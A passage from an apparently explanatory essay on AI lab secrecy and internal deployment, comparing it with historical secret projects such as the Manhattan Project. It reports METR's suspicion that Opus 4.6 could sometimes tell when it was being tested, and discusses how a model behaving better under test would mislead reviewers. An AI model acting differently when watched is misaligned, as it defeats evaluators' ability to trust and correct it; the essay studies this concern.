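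The patent studies also provide little evidence about the effects of a delay of a few months, because the shortest secrecy orders hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. An AI lab's delay keeps outsiders from using something they would otherwise use, in a field that may be moving at twice its former speed.

The public never tried out Colossus, the magnetic exploder or an RBMK, but millions of people use released AI models such as Claude, and researchers such as Betley's group can experiment on them. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for models that a company keeps for internal use, and weakest for those it sells soon after training. Nardo thought it plausible, at perhaps 10 percent, that the generation of models arriving in mid-2026 would be the last to go on general sale. Most companies still need revenue from their best products, which is a strong reason to keep releasing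 them.

METR also suspected that Opus 4.6 could sometimes tell when it was being tested, which a reactor or a torpedo cannot do. A system that behaved better whenever it was tested would mislead a thousand reviewers in the same way, so the shared blind spot in the calculation might be much larger than 40 percent. Better methods would then help more than additional reviewers, but one such method, reading a model's internal activity, requires the access that labs guard most closely.

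AI workers may also remove one of the pressures that loosened secrecy in earlier projects. Groves needed thousands of scientists and engineers, and had to tolerate Oppenheimer's colloquium because they could not do the work without talking to each other. A lab whose research is mostly automated could tell its AI systems everything, read all that they write and delete their memories afterwards. Compartmentalization would hinder such a lab less than it did the Manhattan Project, and the lab would need to recruit fewer people who dislike secrecy. But if it needed only a few dozen cleared employees, they would be the only people who could notice a fault, object to it, or tell anyone outside.
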